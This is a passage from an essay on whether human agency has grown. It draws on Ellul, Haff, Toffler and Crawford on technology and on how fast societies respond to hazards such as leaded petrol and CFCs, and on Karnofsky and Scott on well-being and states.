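| Repair | Mostly nobody; people wait or move | Users can manure tired soil, but nobody can cure blight | Users can reset a fuse, and crews can repair the rest |
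| Change | Users can a little, for example by burning | Users can, often with the consent of neighbours or a lord | Users hardly can, but owners and regulators can |
| Leave | Users can move on, but can hardly give up foraging | A free peasant can, but a serf needs permission | A household can at a price, but a country hardly can |

Foragers do well on the questions about users. When their own knowledge runs out, though, they have nobody to turn to.

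The peasant's case shows that dependence and subjection can vary separately. A serf and a free peasant with similar fields needed rain equally, but only the serf needed a lord's permission to leave. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of England's people, many serfs left anyway, because other landowners were short of workers and asked few questions. They still depended on soil and rain, but they were less subject to their lords because they could work elsewhere.

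Specialists understand and control a power grid far better than its users do. During the Iberian blackout, most people could only wait, but engineers restored the supply and later worked out how it had failed, which nobody could have done for a failed monsoon.

A household can also leave the grid. If it uses 8 kilowatt-hours a day, two large home batteries can hold about three days' supply, and solar panels can recharge them. In a northern winter, the household would probably need a generator too. It would then depend on the factories that make panels and batteries, but this dependence is looser because a factory closure would not affect the household for years, whereas a grid failure cuts off its power immediately.

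People who depend on specialists can become subject to their power. In February 2023 *The Times* reported that agents working for British Gas had forced their way into the homes of vulnerable customers to fit prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out. The regulator, Ofgem, got suppliers to stop forced installations and later let them resume under stricter rules. Control over repairs can also give a company power over its customers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it kept the software needed for some repairs from farmers and independent mechanics. A farmer whose tractor needs such a repair at harvest time has to wait for an authorised dealer, even if someone else might have been able to fix it.

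Dependence on machines doesn't cancel the gain for humanity as a whole, because people can understand, repair and redesign a power grid far better than they could ever understand or control the weather. The gain for any one person is less secure. People have largely exchanged dependence on nature for dependence on one another. They can negotiate with a supplier, but the supplier can also cut them off for an unpaid bill. How much a person benefits from the exchange therefore depends on whether they have other suppliers, legal rights and a vote.

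### Whether technology changes what people want

These tests take people's aims as given. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that technology changes the aims themselves. By "technique" he meant all the methods people have rationally developed for efficiency, including advertising and administration as well as machinery. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who disagrees with Ellul, quotes his claim that technique "has become autonomous". Ellul thought this was true of every modern society, whatever its politics. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, summarised the idea as ends becoming means and means becoming ends. On this view, things people once valued for their own sake come to matter only if they help to achieve something else, while know-how becomes a goal in itself.

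The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used "reverse adaptation" to mean that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes his proposal to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", since an advanced society may have to meet certain technical requirements regardless of who holds office. American electricity companies offer an example of reverse adaptation. They had power to sell and encouraged people to want more of it, joining appliance makers in the 1950s to run a campaign called Live Better Electrically, which urged families to cook and heat with electricity.

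This objection is more serious than Butler's, because agency includes choosing an outcome as well as bringing it about. If the system that satisfies people's wants also creates those wants, people could get what they want every day and still have little agency.

Working hours provide some evidence. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023), in *The Machine Age*, notes that average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, while the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. If pay kept pace with income per head, an hour's work now buys about 5 × 50/40 = 6.25 times as much, and a worker could earn the income of 1930 in

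50 / 6.25 = 8 hours a week

Hardly anyone does this. Skidelsky blames insatiable wants, which are partly natural and partly stimulated by others, and unequal sharing of the gains, which leaves many people working longer than they want to. But an income from 1930 would not buy modern medicine or, for most families, central heating, and people could reasonably prefer these to more leisure. Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that both explanations are partly right. Dutch employees have had a legal right to request shorter hours since 2000, and the average working week is now about 32 hours, the shortest in the European Union. People evidently want more free time than most employers offer, but not nearly as much as a one-day working week would give them.

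Ellul's critics can also reply that every society shapes what its members want. A medieval village did so at least as thoroughly as an advertising agency, and offered fewer alternatives. Agency depends on whether people who notice the influence can resist it, and some clearly can. Old Order Amish congregations in North America decide together which technologies to accept. Many refuse grid electricity but allow batteries, or ban telephones in the house but allow one in a shared hut, to protect family and community life. Their population has more than doubled since 2000, to about 400,000. They still buy steel and medicine from the society around them. The congregation also gains its control over technology partly by limiting its members' choices, since a baptised member who breaks the rules may be shunned by family and friends.

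Whole countries have also refused efficient technologies. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023 while they still worked. Whether or not this was wise, it is hard to explain if technique is autonomous. Winner himself did not think resistance was hopeless. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, he asks how people can limit technology to suit "our best sense of who we are", a question that would make little sense if they had no choice.

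### People as parts of a larger system

Peter Haff, a physicist and geologist at Duke University, goes further than Ellul. He groups the world's people and all their artefacts into what he calls the technosphere, which he compares to the atmosphere or the biosphere. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) proposed six rules for how the technosphere operates. One of them, the rule of impotence, holds that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.

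*Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) centres on three rules. Every system has the intrinsic purpose of surviving, though this need not involve consciousness or intention. The system's parts act to support that purpose, and the system induces them to do so by providing for them, rewarding them or compelling them. People are parts of the technosphere, so they have to help supply it with energy and materials. In *The Anthropocene Illusion*, Haff says that the analysis begins by lumping people with other parts such as hammers and washing machines.

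Haff argues that people cannot control the technosphere because it can behave in more ways than they know of or can regulate. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety makes the idea precise. Suppose that D different disturbances can hit a system, that its operator has R possible responses, and that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then arise from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so

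number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

An operator with 8 responses to 64 kinds of fault cannot keep the number of outcomes below 8, however clever the operator is.

The law is correct, but the operator can still have agency. If the lights stay on in all eight outcomes, the operator has achieved the goal. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, but it can keep a room warm in many kinds of weather because nobody cares exactly how the air is moving. People need enough control over the outcomes they care about, which is much less than control over everything.

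Haff's first rule also fails to show that people serve the systems they depend on. If every system has the purpose of surviving, then so does a whirlpool, but a swimmer caught in a whirlpool does not serve it. Haff has stretched the meaning of "purpose" much as Butler stretched that of "slavery". The rule of impotence is more convincing, since one person can do very little about the world's energy system. But large groups can do more, as countries did when they phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

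Haff expects people to need ever more energy to maintain and improve their well-being, but he also thinks energy use cannot rise indefinitely. The European Union partly contradicts the first claim, because it used about a fifth less primary energy in 2023 than in 2006 while its economy grew by roughly a fifth. But some of the saving came from importing goods that took energy to make elsewhere, and world energy use is still rising.

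Others accept Haff's description of a worldwide system but not his conclusion about control. *Gaian Systems* objects that he champions the interests of the technosphere, and considers a humane technosphere conceivable. Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, argues that people need to rein it in with new technologies for collecting and acting on data, though he concedes that the project has an air of hubris. Even Haff recommends that people compromise with the technosphere and plan new arrangements for the long run, which is useful advice only if they have some influence over it.

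### Technology that evolves with its users

The computer scientist Edward Lee revives Butler's comparison with evolution but leaves out the master race. In *Are We Losing Control?* he writes that for most of a 40-year career he believed the software he designed was purely the result of his own decisions, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". He argues that programming languages, libraries and other tools shape a program more than its author's decisions do, and that its success depends at least as much on the surrounding culture as on its design. Engineers supply the mutations, users and markets select among them, and the survivors change the users in turn. Lee concludes that people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it, and that they can at best nudge it.

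Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copy old boats, and bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. The American botanist Asa Gray compared the evolution of boats to that of species in 1860, three years before Butler's letter.

But the example also counts against Lee. Fishermen want boats that come home, and by copying the ones that do, they get better boats without anyone understanding why the design works. Plant breeders likewise improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Selection can therefore increase people's agency when what survives is what they want. The problem arises when survival depends on something else. An app funded by advertising may spread because it holds people's attention, even if many users wish they spent less time on it. People can then regain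 some control by changing what makes a product succeed, for example by paying for the app directly. Lee similarly suggests that social networks would have developed differently if users had been happy to pay for them.

He is more pessimistic about bans, and writes that outlawing specific technology developments "will not be effective". Leaded petrol is evidence against this as a general rule. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s because lead cheaply stopped engines from knocking, and it spread to almost every country. Governments then restricted and banned it one after another, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. This took almost a century, and the lead harmed a great many children in the meantime, but people did get rid of a cheap, very successful technology because they decided they did not want it.

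## Whether people adapt as fast as the world changes

People took almost a century to get rid of leaded petrol. If they take that long with each harmful technology, and such technologies arrive faster every decade, unsolved problems could accumulate even if people eventually solve every one. Whether agency grows therefore depends partly on how fast people adapt, which means detecting a change and responding to it to limit the harm.

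### Toffler's future shock

The American journalist Alvin Toffler argued in 1965 that most people would not adapt fast enough. He had covered Congress in the late 1950s, while jet travel and television were spreading, and recalled in a 1994 interview reposted by Afflictor that he had thought the political system was blind to such changes. His essay *The Future as a Way of Life*, in the magazine *Horizon*, compared rapid change to culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a strange country. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes his suggestion that readers picture everyone in a society, including its "weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", arriving in a new world all at once. He called the result future shock, which people cannot escape by returning to the past as a traveller can escape culture shock by going home.

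Toffler expanded the essay into a bestselling book, *Future Shock*, in 1970. In the excerpt published by Random House, he defines future shock as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future". He admitted that no medical index listed the condition, but he expected millions of people to become less and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. He did not think this was inevitable. According to Crawford at The Roots of Progress, the 1965 essay ends by saying that people should manage the transition if they form a clearer idea of what lies ahead.

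Slaughter (2001) connects Toffler's book with a wider feeling that the future was no longer natural but made by what people did or failed to do. This feeling is close to a belief in agency, but it evidently frightened many people.

The computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that technological change was accelerating. In an essay also called *Future Shock* (1971), he argued that technology had transformed daily life between 1890 and 1920 but had changed it much more slowly in the thirty years before he wrote. The growth in car ownership fits the first half of this claim, since Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900 and about 8 million in 1920. McCarthy blamed much of the stress of the late 1960s on social, political and ideological change.

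Records of violence and mental illness give Toffler only partial support. The American homicide rate doubled between 1965 and 1980, but by 2014 it was below its 1965 level. The world's suicide rate fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2019, while the American rate rose. China's suicide rate has fallen by more than half since the 1990s, although few countries have ever changed faster, which is evidence against rapid change being the main cause of suicide. Depression among American teenagers fits Toffler better. About 8% reported a major depressive episode in 2010 and about 20% in 2021, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase is due to smartphones.

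Fortune's *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now* (2017) reports a worldwide survey in which 53% said business and industry were changing too fast, and many feared losing their jobs to automation or for lack of skills. But people can worry about money without being disoriented by change. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a futurist concluded that people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, but granted that one could make a case for either view.

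### Crawford's answer

Crawford accepts that change keeps getting faster, but he thinks people also detect and respond to it faster, partly because many of the technologies that speed up change, such as the internet, also speed up the response. His reply is mainly about what societies can do, so it doesn't settle whether individuals feel overwhelmed.

Some of his examples are weak. He notes that the printing press helped to cause more than a century of religious wars, and thinks the internet is on course to do less damage, though it is only about thirty years old. The printing press would also have looked harmless at that age, since Gutenberg was printing by about 1450 and Luther did not write his theses against indulgences until 1517.

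Besides warning of his own confirmation bias, Crawford asked readers for counterexamples or a more systematic treatment.

### Matches and watch dials

Crawford's most precise comparison is between two products that destroyed workers' jaws. Manufacturers began using white phosphorus in matches in 1830, and governments did not widely ban it until 1912, 82 years later. Watchmakers used radium paint for glowing dials from about 1914. Crawford could not find out when they stopped, but guessed 1960 or perhaps 1970, which gives a delay of at most 56 years.

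The dates for phosphorus are about right. A Viennese doctor, Friedrich Lorinser, diagnosed the first case in 1839, in a woman who had breathed the vapour at work for five years. Finland banned the matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. An international treaty against them took effect only in 1912, the year the US Congress passed a prohibitive tax on them, and China waited until 1925. Detecting the disease therefore took about nine years, and the main response took another 73. For most of that time manufacturers could have used red phosphorus, which was much safer but cost more.

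The length of the delay for radium depends heavily on the choice of end date. Dial painters, most of them young women, swallowed radium because they shaped their brushes with their lips. A New York dentist described the resulting jaw disease in 1924, and employers had largely stopped the practice within a few years. Researchers who followed the painters for decades found bone cancers almost entirely among those who had started before then. The delay was about 15 years if measured to the end of this most dangerous practice, so Crawford's example is better than he realised. The problem was also easy to solve because employers could keep selling the same product.

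### When a shorter delay is enough

A shorter delay does not by itself mean less harm. As a first approximation,

harm ≈ pace of change × delay in responding

If the delay falls from 82 years to 56, harm falls only if the pace rises by less than

82 / 56 ≈ 1.46 times

The two products appeared 84 years apart, so the pace of response could have grown by no more than about 0.45% a year. The world economy grew by roughly 1.5% a year over that period and ended about 3.5 times as large. If new hazards had multiplied as fast as the economy, total harm would have been 3.5 × 56/82 ≈ 2.4 times as great despite the faster response. With a delay of 15 years instead of 56, total harm would have fallen by about a third. Nobody knows how fast hazards multiplied, so the example can't show whether people were catching up or falling behind.

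The formula also assumes that a product does the same harm every year, whereas most products spread. If the yearly harm starts at r and grows at a rate g, the total after a delay of d years is

r × (e^(gd) − 1) / g

At 3% growth a year, cutting the delay from 82 years to 56 divides the total by about 2.45, compared with 1.46 if there were no growth, because the years it prevents are the last and worst ones. This favours Crawford's argument because it makes quick responses more valuable.

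But a product that spreads quickly can do enormous harm before people respond, even if they respond quickly. The sedative thalidomide was sold in West Germany only from 1957 to 1961, but it injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The painkiller Vioxx was sold from 1999 to 2004, and about 80 million people took it. By one estimate, it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, argues that new technologies can now affect the whole world long before anyone fully understands their consequences.

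### Ozone, lead and carbon dioxide

Crawford's best example of early detection is the ozone layer. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal ozone hole that nobody had predicted over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped making them by 1996.

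People responded to ozone depletion before most of the possible harm happened, but they were lucky. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed everywhere by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

In 1921 Midgley had also discovered the lead additive for petrol. People recognised its danger much sooner. In October 1924, less than two years after the first sales, five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. The next year, public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For about forty years, the industry paid for most of the research on the additive's safety. According to The Consilience Project, American cars released more than 200 million pounds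 of lead in 1979.

Restrictions on lead worked well once governments imposed them. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. This is a poor measure of the harm done by the delay in restricting leaded petrol, because it covers lead from all sources, and other estimates are several times lower.

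| Hazard | On sale from | Clear warning | Ended in most rich countries | Years from sale to warning | Years from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches | 1830 | 1839 | 1912 | 9 | 73 |
| Radium paint | 1914 | 1924 | 1970 at the latest | 10 | 46 at most |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924 | 2000 | 1 | 76 |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1996 | 44 | 22 |

Neither delay has steadily shortened. Leaded petrol lasted almost as long as phosphorus matches, although experts noticed the danger sooner and had far better science. The response to CFCs was probably quick because only a few companies made them and those companies could develop substitutes.

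Carbon dioxide is the hardest case for Crawford. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the amount in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6 °C, though he expected the warming to be pleasant. In 1965, the year of Toffler's essay, President Johnson's science advisers warned that burning fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. Yearly global emissions from these fuels have since more than tripled. Scientists have become much better at detecting the change, but emissions are hard to cut because people burn fossil fuels for almost everything they do, and each country pays for its own cuts while sharing the benefit with all the others.

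People have got much better at surviving some kinds of extreme weather. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed roughly 3,400 by the official count, because the country had built shelters and a warning system. Bangladesh, a poor country, adapted this much within two generations. But shelters don't slow the warming or protect crops or low-lying land.

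### Influenza and covid

Crawford also thinks the world was much better able to respond to covid than to the influenza of 1918. Death rates from pandemics seem to have fallen sharply. The Black Death killed perhaps 30% of the people in the places it reached, the 1918 influenza killed about 3% of the world's population, and covid killed about 0.3%. A historian quoted by Mind Matters (2021) put covid's death rate at 0.066% by official counts and 0.26% by *The Economist*'s highest estimate, and more people have died since.

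Bubonic plague and Covid are different diseases, though. Plague kills roughly half of untreated patients, while Covid would kill far fewer even without modern medicine. A writer at the Center for Global Development guesses that for most of history people wouldn't have recognised Covid as a new disease, because fatal lung infections were so common.

The age of the population also complicates the comparison. The 1918 virus killed many healthy adults in their twenties and thirties, whereas covid was most dangerous to the old. Early in the pandemic, an infected person's risk of dying was about 0.01% at age 25, 1.4% at 65 and 15% at 85. If everyone had caught covid and died at these rates, it would have killed about 1.3% of the American population of 2020 but only 0.3% of the much younger population of 1920. Longer lives, an achievement of medicine, therefore made covid about four times as deadly.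 This calculation leaves out the poorer care patients would have received in 1920.

Vaccines can explain only part of the difference between 3% and 0.3%. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that they prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use, while a later analysis led by John Ioannidis put the number at only 2.5 million up to 2024. If covid killed about 27 million people, then even with the higher estimate the toll without vaccines would have been

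(27 million + 20 million) / 7.9 billion ≈ 0.6%

This is still only a fifth of the 1918 rate. Treatment also helped. British researchers showed in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Distancing also delayed many infections until people could get a vaccine, but nobody knows exactly how many lives this saved.

The speed of the scientific response supports Crawford's argument better than the death rate does. In 1918 many doctors blamed influenza on a bacterium. Scientists did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933, and vaccines followed in the 1940s. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. In Upworthy Science's *More Progress, Faster, Is Our Best Defense Against This Pandemic*, written before there was a vaccine, Crawford lists other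 tools that patients in 1918 lacked, including ventilators and an emergency phone number. He concedes that cars and planes let a new disease spread faster, so here too both the spread of disease and the response to it have sped up.

If the 1918 virus spread today, the death toll would very likely be well below 3%, mostly because of medicine. Most of its victims probably died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics, as The MIT Press Reader's *A Complete History of Pandemics* notes. Doctors still have much less to offer against pneumonia caused by the virus itself.

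### Dangerous drugs

To avoid confirmation bias, a researcher would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out. A good sample might be every drug licensed or every pesticide registered over a century. For each one, the researcher would record when sales began, when the first warning came, when someone first acted on it, and how many people the product harmed in the meantime. The sample would have to include hazards that nobody has dealt with yet, because leaving them out would make responses look faster than they are.

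Nobody seems to have done this for technology in general. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* collects many detailed histories, but mostly of warnings that people ignored, so it probably has the opposite bias to Crawford's list.

The nearest thing to a systematic test is in medicine. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every prescription drug that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn for safety reasons since 1950. Harm was reported sooner after launch for more recent drugs. For drugs launched after 1960, the first report took a median of 4 years, and withdrawal took another 3. But among these drugs, the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently get shorter, and faster reports did not lead to faster action.

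The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in 95 drugs that killed people (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*). Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% came off the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years. Reports of deaths came sooner for newer drugs, but the delay between the first report and withdrawal had not shortened in sixty years.

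The way the studies chose drugs may exaggerate progress. A drug launched in 2005 could be on a list that ends in 2013 only if it left the market within eight years, whereas a drug launched in 1955 could have taken 58. Newer drugs on the list therefore tend to have shorter delays whether or not regulators have improved. This could explain some of the apparent progress in detection. It would also tend to make responses look faster, so the lack of progress there is more troubling.

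Delay is sometimes justified. Many patients die of other causes while taking a drug, and withdrawing a useful drug too early also leads to deaths. Most withdrawals in both studies rested on reports of individual cases, which are weak evidence, so regulators often had reason to hesitate. Regulators can also respond by adding a warning to the label, and the studies did not count drugs that stayed on sale with one. Still, if better communications and more science automatically sped up responses, one would expect to see that in an industry with full-time regulators and constant monitoring.

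How well people are protected also depends on where they live. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in one country only. European countries withdrew an average of about six drugs each, and African countries about one. When African regulators withdrew a drug, they usually took longer after the first report than regulators in Europe or North America, so patients there could keep taking a drug that doctors elsewhere already knew was dangerous.

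## Whose agency has grown

The claim that human agency has grown could mean that individuals control more of their own lives, that people who rule or own things control more of everyone else's, or that humanity as a whole has more control over its future. Any one of these could increase while another decreased. For example, when European regulators withdraw a dangerous drug and African patients keep taking it, humanity has detected the danger, but this does those patients little good.

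### What individuals can do and how well they live

In *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*, Holden Karnofsky tries to follow the average person from prehistory to the present. He judges events by how much they changed people's empowerment, meaning their options and capabilities, or their well-being, which includes health, safety and fulfilment. He notes that people could gain options and still have worse lives. By this standard, he treats the lenses that led to spectacles and microscopes as far more important than Charlemagne, whom he leaves out. His table of history gives one column to all of prehistory and six to the last 200 years.

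Neither idea is quite the same as agency, and empowerment is mostly capability. Whether people run their own lives comes under freedom, which Karnofsky, in *Has life gotten better?*, treats as one part of the quality of life and as one of the hardest parts to measure. His findings for each period are roughly these:

| Period | What people could do | How well they lived | How free they were |
|---|---|---|---|
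| Before farming | Little, with slow change | Worse than in rich countries today | Unknown |
| Start of farming | Some gain, hard to date | Probably worse than before | Probably less free |
| From then to 1300 | Higher by about 1 CE, then flat for 1,000 years | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1300–1800 | Slow gain | Fewer murders in Europe, otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Since 1800 | Very fast gain | Much better | Probably freer |

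For the time before farming, Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* relies on skeletons and recent studies of foragers. It reports that about 20% of forager children died before their first birthday and 35% before the age of 15, against less than 1% in rich countries now. In three nomadic societies, violent deaths ranged from 42 per 100,000 people a year among the !Kung of southern Africa to 330 among the Murngin of Australia. Karnofsky's estimates for the world today run from 7 to 35. The evidence that foragers had far more free time is weak. One famous study found that the !Kung worked only 12 to 19 hours a week, but it counted only time spent finding food. With cooking, toolmaking and other chores, they worked well over 40 hours.

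Karnofsky guesses that farming then brought more hierarchy and slavery, and perhaps doubled the rate of violent death, while child mortality and height hardly changed. He calls the next several thousand years the "mystery period", because he found almost no usable data on them. People in the Mediterranean had bigger houses and better tools by Roman times, but Karnofsky thinks they may have become richer and more powerful without becoming better off (*Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*).

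Karnofsky also drew a chart of the average quality of life over the last 300,000 years. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he explains that he mostly used income per head, but counted life in a nomadic, fairly equal band as equivalent to having four times the income. He assumed that 75% of people lived in such bands before farming. Income per head barely changed when farming began, so the fall in his chart at that point comes from this adjustment, which he admits was somewhat arbitrary. The chart reflects his judgement, and he says that better data on slavery or happiness could change his mind in either direction.

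Much better evidence is available for the period since 1800. Child mortality, hunger, illiteracy and working hours have all fallen, while suicide rates have stayed roughly flat and drug deaths have risen since 1990. Karnofsky's evidence on freedom is mainly the number of democracies, which has risen since 1900, and human rights scores, which have risen since 1946. So individuals have very probably gained agency over the last two centuries, but nobody knows whether the average person gained any in the ten thousand years before that.

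### People whom the average hides

Between 1790 and 1860, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. One reason was the cotton gin, invented in 1793, which separated cotton fibre from its seeds and made the crop far more profitable. The free population grew even faster, so the enslaved share of the total fell from 18% to 13%. The average American's freedom could therefore have risen even though more than five times as many people as in 1790 had almost no say over where they lived, what work they did or whether they could keep their children.

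By the late 1850s, the American South supplied more than three-quarters of the cotton in British mills. British families who bought cheap shirts gained some control over what they wore, but this depended partly on denying enslaved workers control over their own lives. The spread of cycling also depended partly on forced labour. Europeans took it up in the 1890s on air-filled tyres, which were made with rubber, and agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced villagers in the Congo to gather rubber, often by holding their wives hostage until the men brought enough.

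Karnofsky found no long-run data on slavery or colonial rule, though he thinks both have clearly declined since the mid-nineteenth century. Some figures support this view. By the UN's count, about 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in territories that did not govern themselves in 1945, and fewer than 2 million do now. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, which is far more than American planters ever held but only about 0.35% of the world's population.

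Women's agency is hard to see in averages for whole societies or even for households. In *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*, Karnofsky uses a 1986 survey of 33 forager societies by the archaeologist Brian Hayden and colleagues. In 25 of them, women apparently could not become leaders, and in 19 they had little or no say in the band's affairs. Only two, the Mara and the Agta, looked like good candidates for equality. This is evidence against an egalitarian past, but leaders of small bands usually had little power, so being unable to lead one limited a woman's agency less than being unable to hold office in a kingdom.

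Household machines gave women more free time, but women also needed legal rights to decide how to use it. A French family in 1960 might have owned a car, a refrigerator and a washing machine, but until 1965 the husband could legally object to his wife taking a job.

### Grain, taxes and the cost of leaving

The political scientist James C. Scott argued that farming mainly increased the agency of rulers. In his 2011 lecture *The Long Golden Age of Barbarians*, he pointed out that almost every early state lived on grain. A ruler cared less about how much people produced than about how much he could find, carry off and store. Wheat, rice and maize grow above ground and ripen all at once, so a tax collector could see how much a farmer had grown and take a share that would keep. Cassava is much harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground for two years after it ripens, and a collector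 who digs it up has a heavy load that is worth little and soon rots.

Rulers also had to keep farmers in place. Under China's Tang dynasty, the penalty for leaving one's native place was thirty blows, and vagrants faced three years of forced labour. Early states also raided their neighbours for captives. *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes Scott's claim in *Against the Grain* that much or even most of these states' population was unfree.

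His most telling example comes from the American South after the Civil War, when many freed people lived by hunting, gardening and keeping a few animals on open land, and worked for wages only when they needed cash. Planters could not run plantations without their labor. In the 1880s, Southern states passed fence laws that stopped freed people from grazing animals on the commons, and many had to go back to working for landowners, often as sharecroppers.

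A simple model makes the logic clearer. Suppose that a farmer harvests y in the valley, could harvest z by moving elsewhere, and expects to lose p by leaving, through punishment or the cost of the move. The farmer will stay as long as the harvest after tax is worth at least z − p, so the most a ruler can take is

maximum tax = y − z + p

If a farmer harvests 1,000 kg in a valley but could freely leave and harvest 400 kg in the hills, the ruler can take up to 600 kg before the farmer would do better by leaving. If irrigation then raises the valley harvest to 1,300 kg, the ruler can take 900 kg, and the farmer still keeps 400 kg. Laws against flight make leaving harder (raising p), and fence laws reduce what people could get elsewhere (lowering z), so both let a ruler or landowner take more even if the harvest stays the same. The Black Death helped English serfs by raising z, because other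 landowners were short of workers.

The main objection to Scott is that people may have set up the first states for their own benefit. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, tested this in southern Iraq, where a river changed course about 5,000 years ago. Farmers on the old bank had watered their fields by cutting a small channel, but now they needed long canals across other people's land. New states appeared where the river had left, and people there dug canals and began to pay tribute. If early rulers had mainly wanted to seize crops, they should have set up states where the land still had water.

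Heldring told the American Economic Association (*Testing two theories of the origin of government*, 2023) that these governments later centralised the means of enforcing their decisions, which gave the enforcers power over everyone else. So even if states began as cooperation, farmers could still have ended up under rulers they could not escape.

Another objection is that grain mattered less than geography. *The Origins of States*, a post by the social scientist Alice Evans, describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared each area's productivity with the average of the areas around it. The difference is close to y − z in the model. States arose mostly in places much more productive than their surroundings, such as the Nile valley. Before they had states, 76% of societies in such places had public works such as irrigation or food stores, against 20% of comparable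 societies elsewhere. Evans therefore suspects that the link between cereals and states may be spurious. She also argues that cooperation and coercion went together, as in Athens, where male citizens debated as equals and kept women and slaves subordinate.

But grain does seem to have mattered. In *The Origin of the State*, the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali find that growing cereals led to hierarchy, but find no similar effect of productive land. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate which traits came first. Grain most likely came before states and predicted later taxation, while intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. They warn that some of their samples are small and that their causal conclusions depend on the model's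 assumptions. The archaeologist Guy Middleton (2019), who reviewed *Against the Grain* favourably, called the idea that only cereals could support taxation interesting but open to debate. The Incas relied partly on potatoes, which they freeze-dried, and this suggests that what mattered was whether a crop could be stored.

Scott seems to be right that storable crops and blocked escape routes helped rulers control people, but his case is weaker if he means that this is why states began. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) cites him for the view that most of humanity lived outside states until about the seventeenth century, which is probably an exaggeration. A Chinese census of 2 CE counted about 58 million people, and the Roman Empire had perhaps 60 million. Together that is almost half of a world population of around 250 million, before counting Persia or the kingdoms of India. Many of these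 people rarely met an official, though, and empires often collapsed. Middleton agrees with Scott that a collapse could benefit the people at the bottom.

Scott also argues that many forest foragers in India and South America were descended from farmers who had fled war, disease or taxes. If so, they had more agency than their simple tools suggest, because they had chosen a life that rulers could not easily reach. They would also be a poor guide to life before farming, which would weaken some of Karnofsky's evidence.

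Rulers can now reach almost everyone. In early Southeast Asia, according to Scott, a king's authority barely extended beyond the palace walls during the monsoon rains. The French government now collects taxes year-round, and they equal more than 40% of what the country produces. French citizens get much of this back in pensions, schools and hospitals, and they can vote the government out, so its power is partly theirs. Despite the long-run rise of democracy, many people still lack this protection. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978, though the figure depends heavily on its decision to classify India as an autocracy.

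Employers also gain when workers find it hard to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated that non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival firm, bind about one American worker in five. These clauses lower z in the model. In 2024 a court blocked the commission's attempt to ban them.

### Steering the world as a whole

Even if every individual had more agency, humanity as a whole might not. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that physics would have best explained events ten billion years ago, evolution ten million years ago, and the spread of ideas and customs ten thousand years ago. Unlike these processes, people can look ahead, so they can steer, or deliberately influence, the long-run course of the world.

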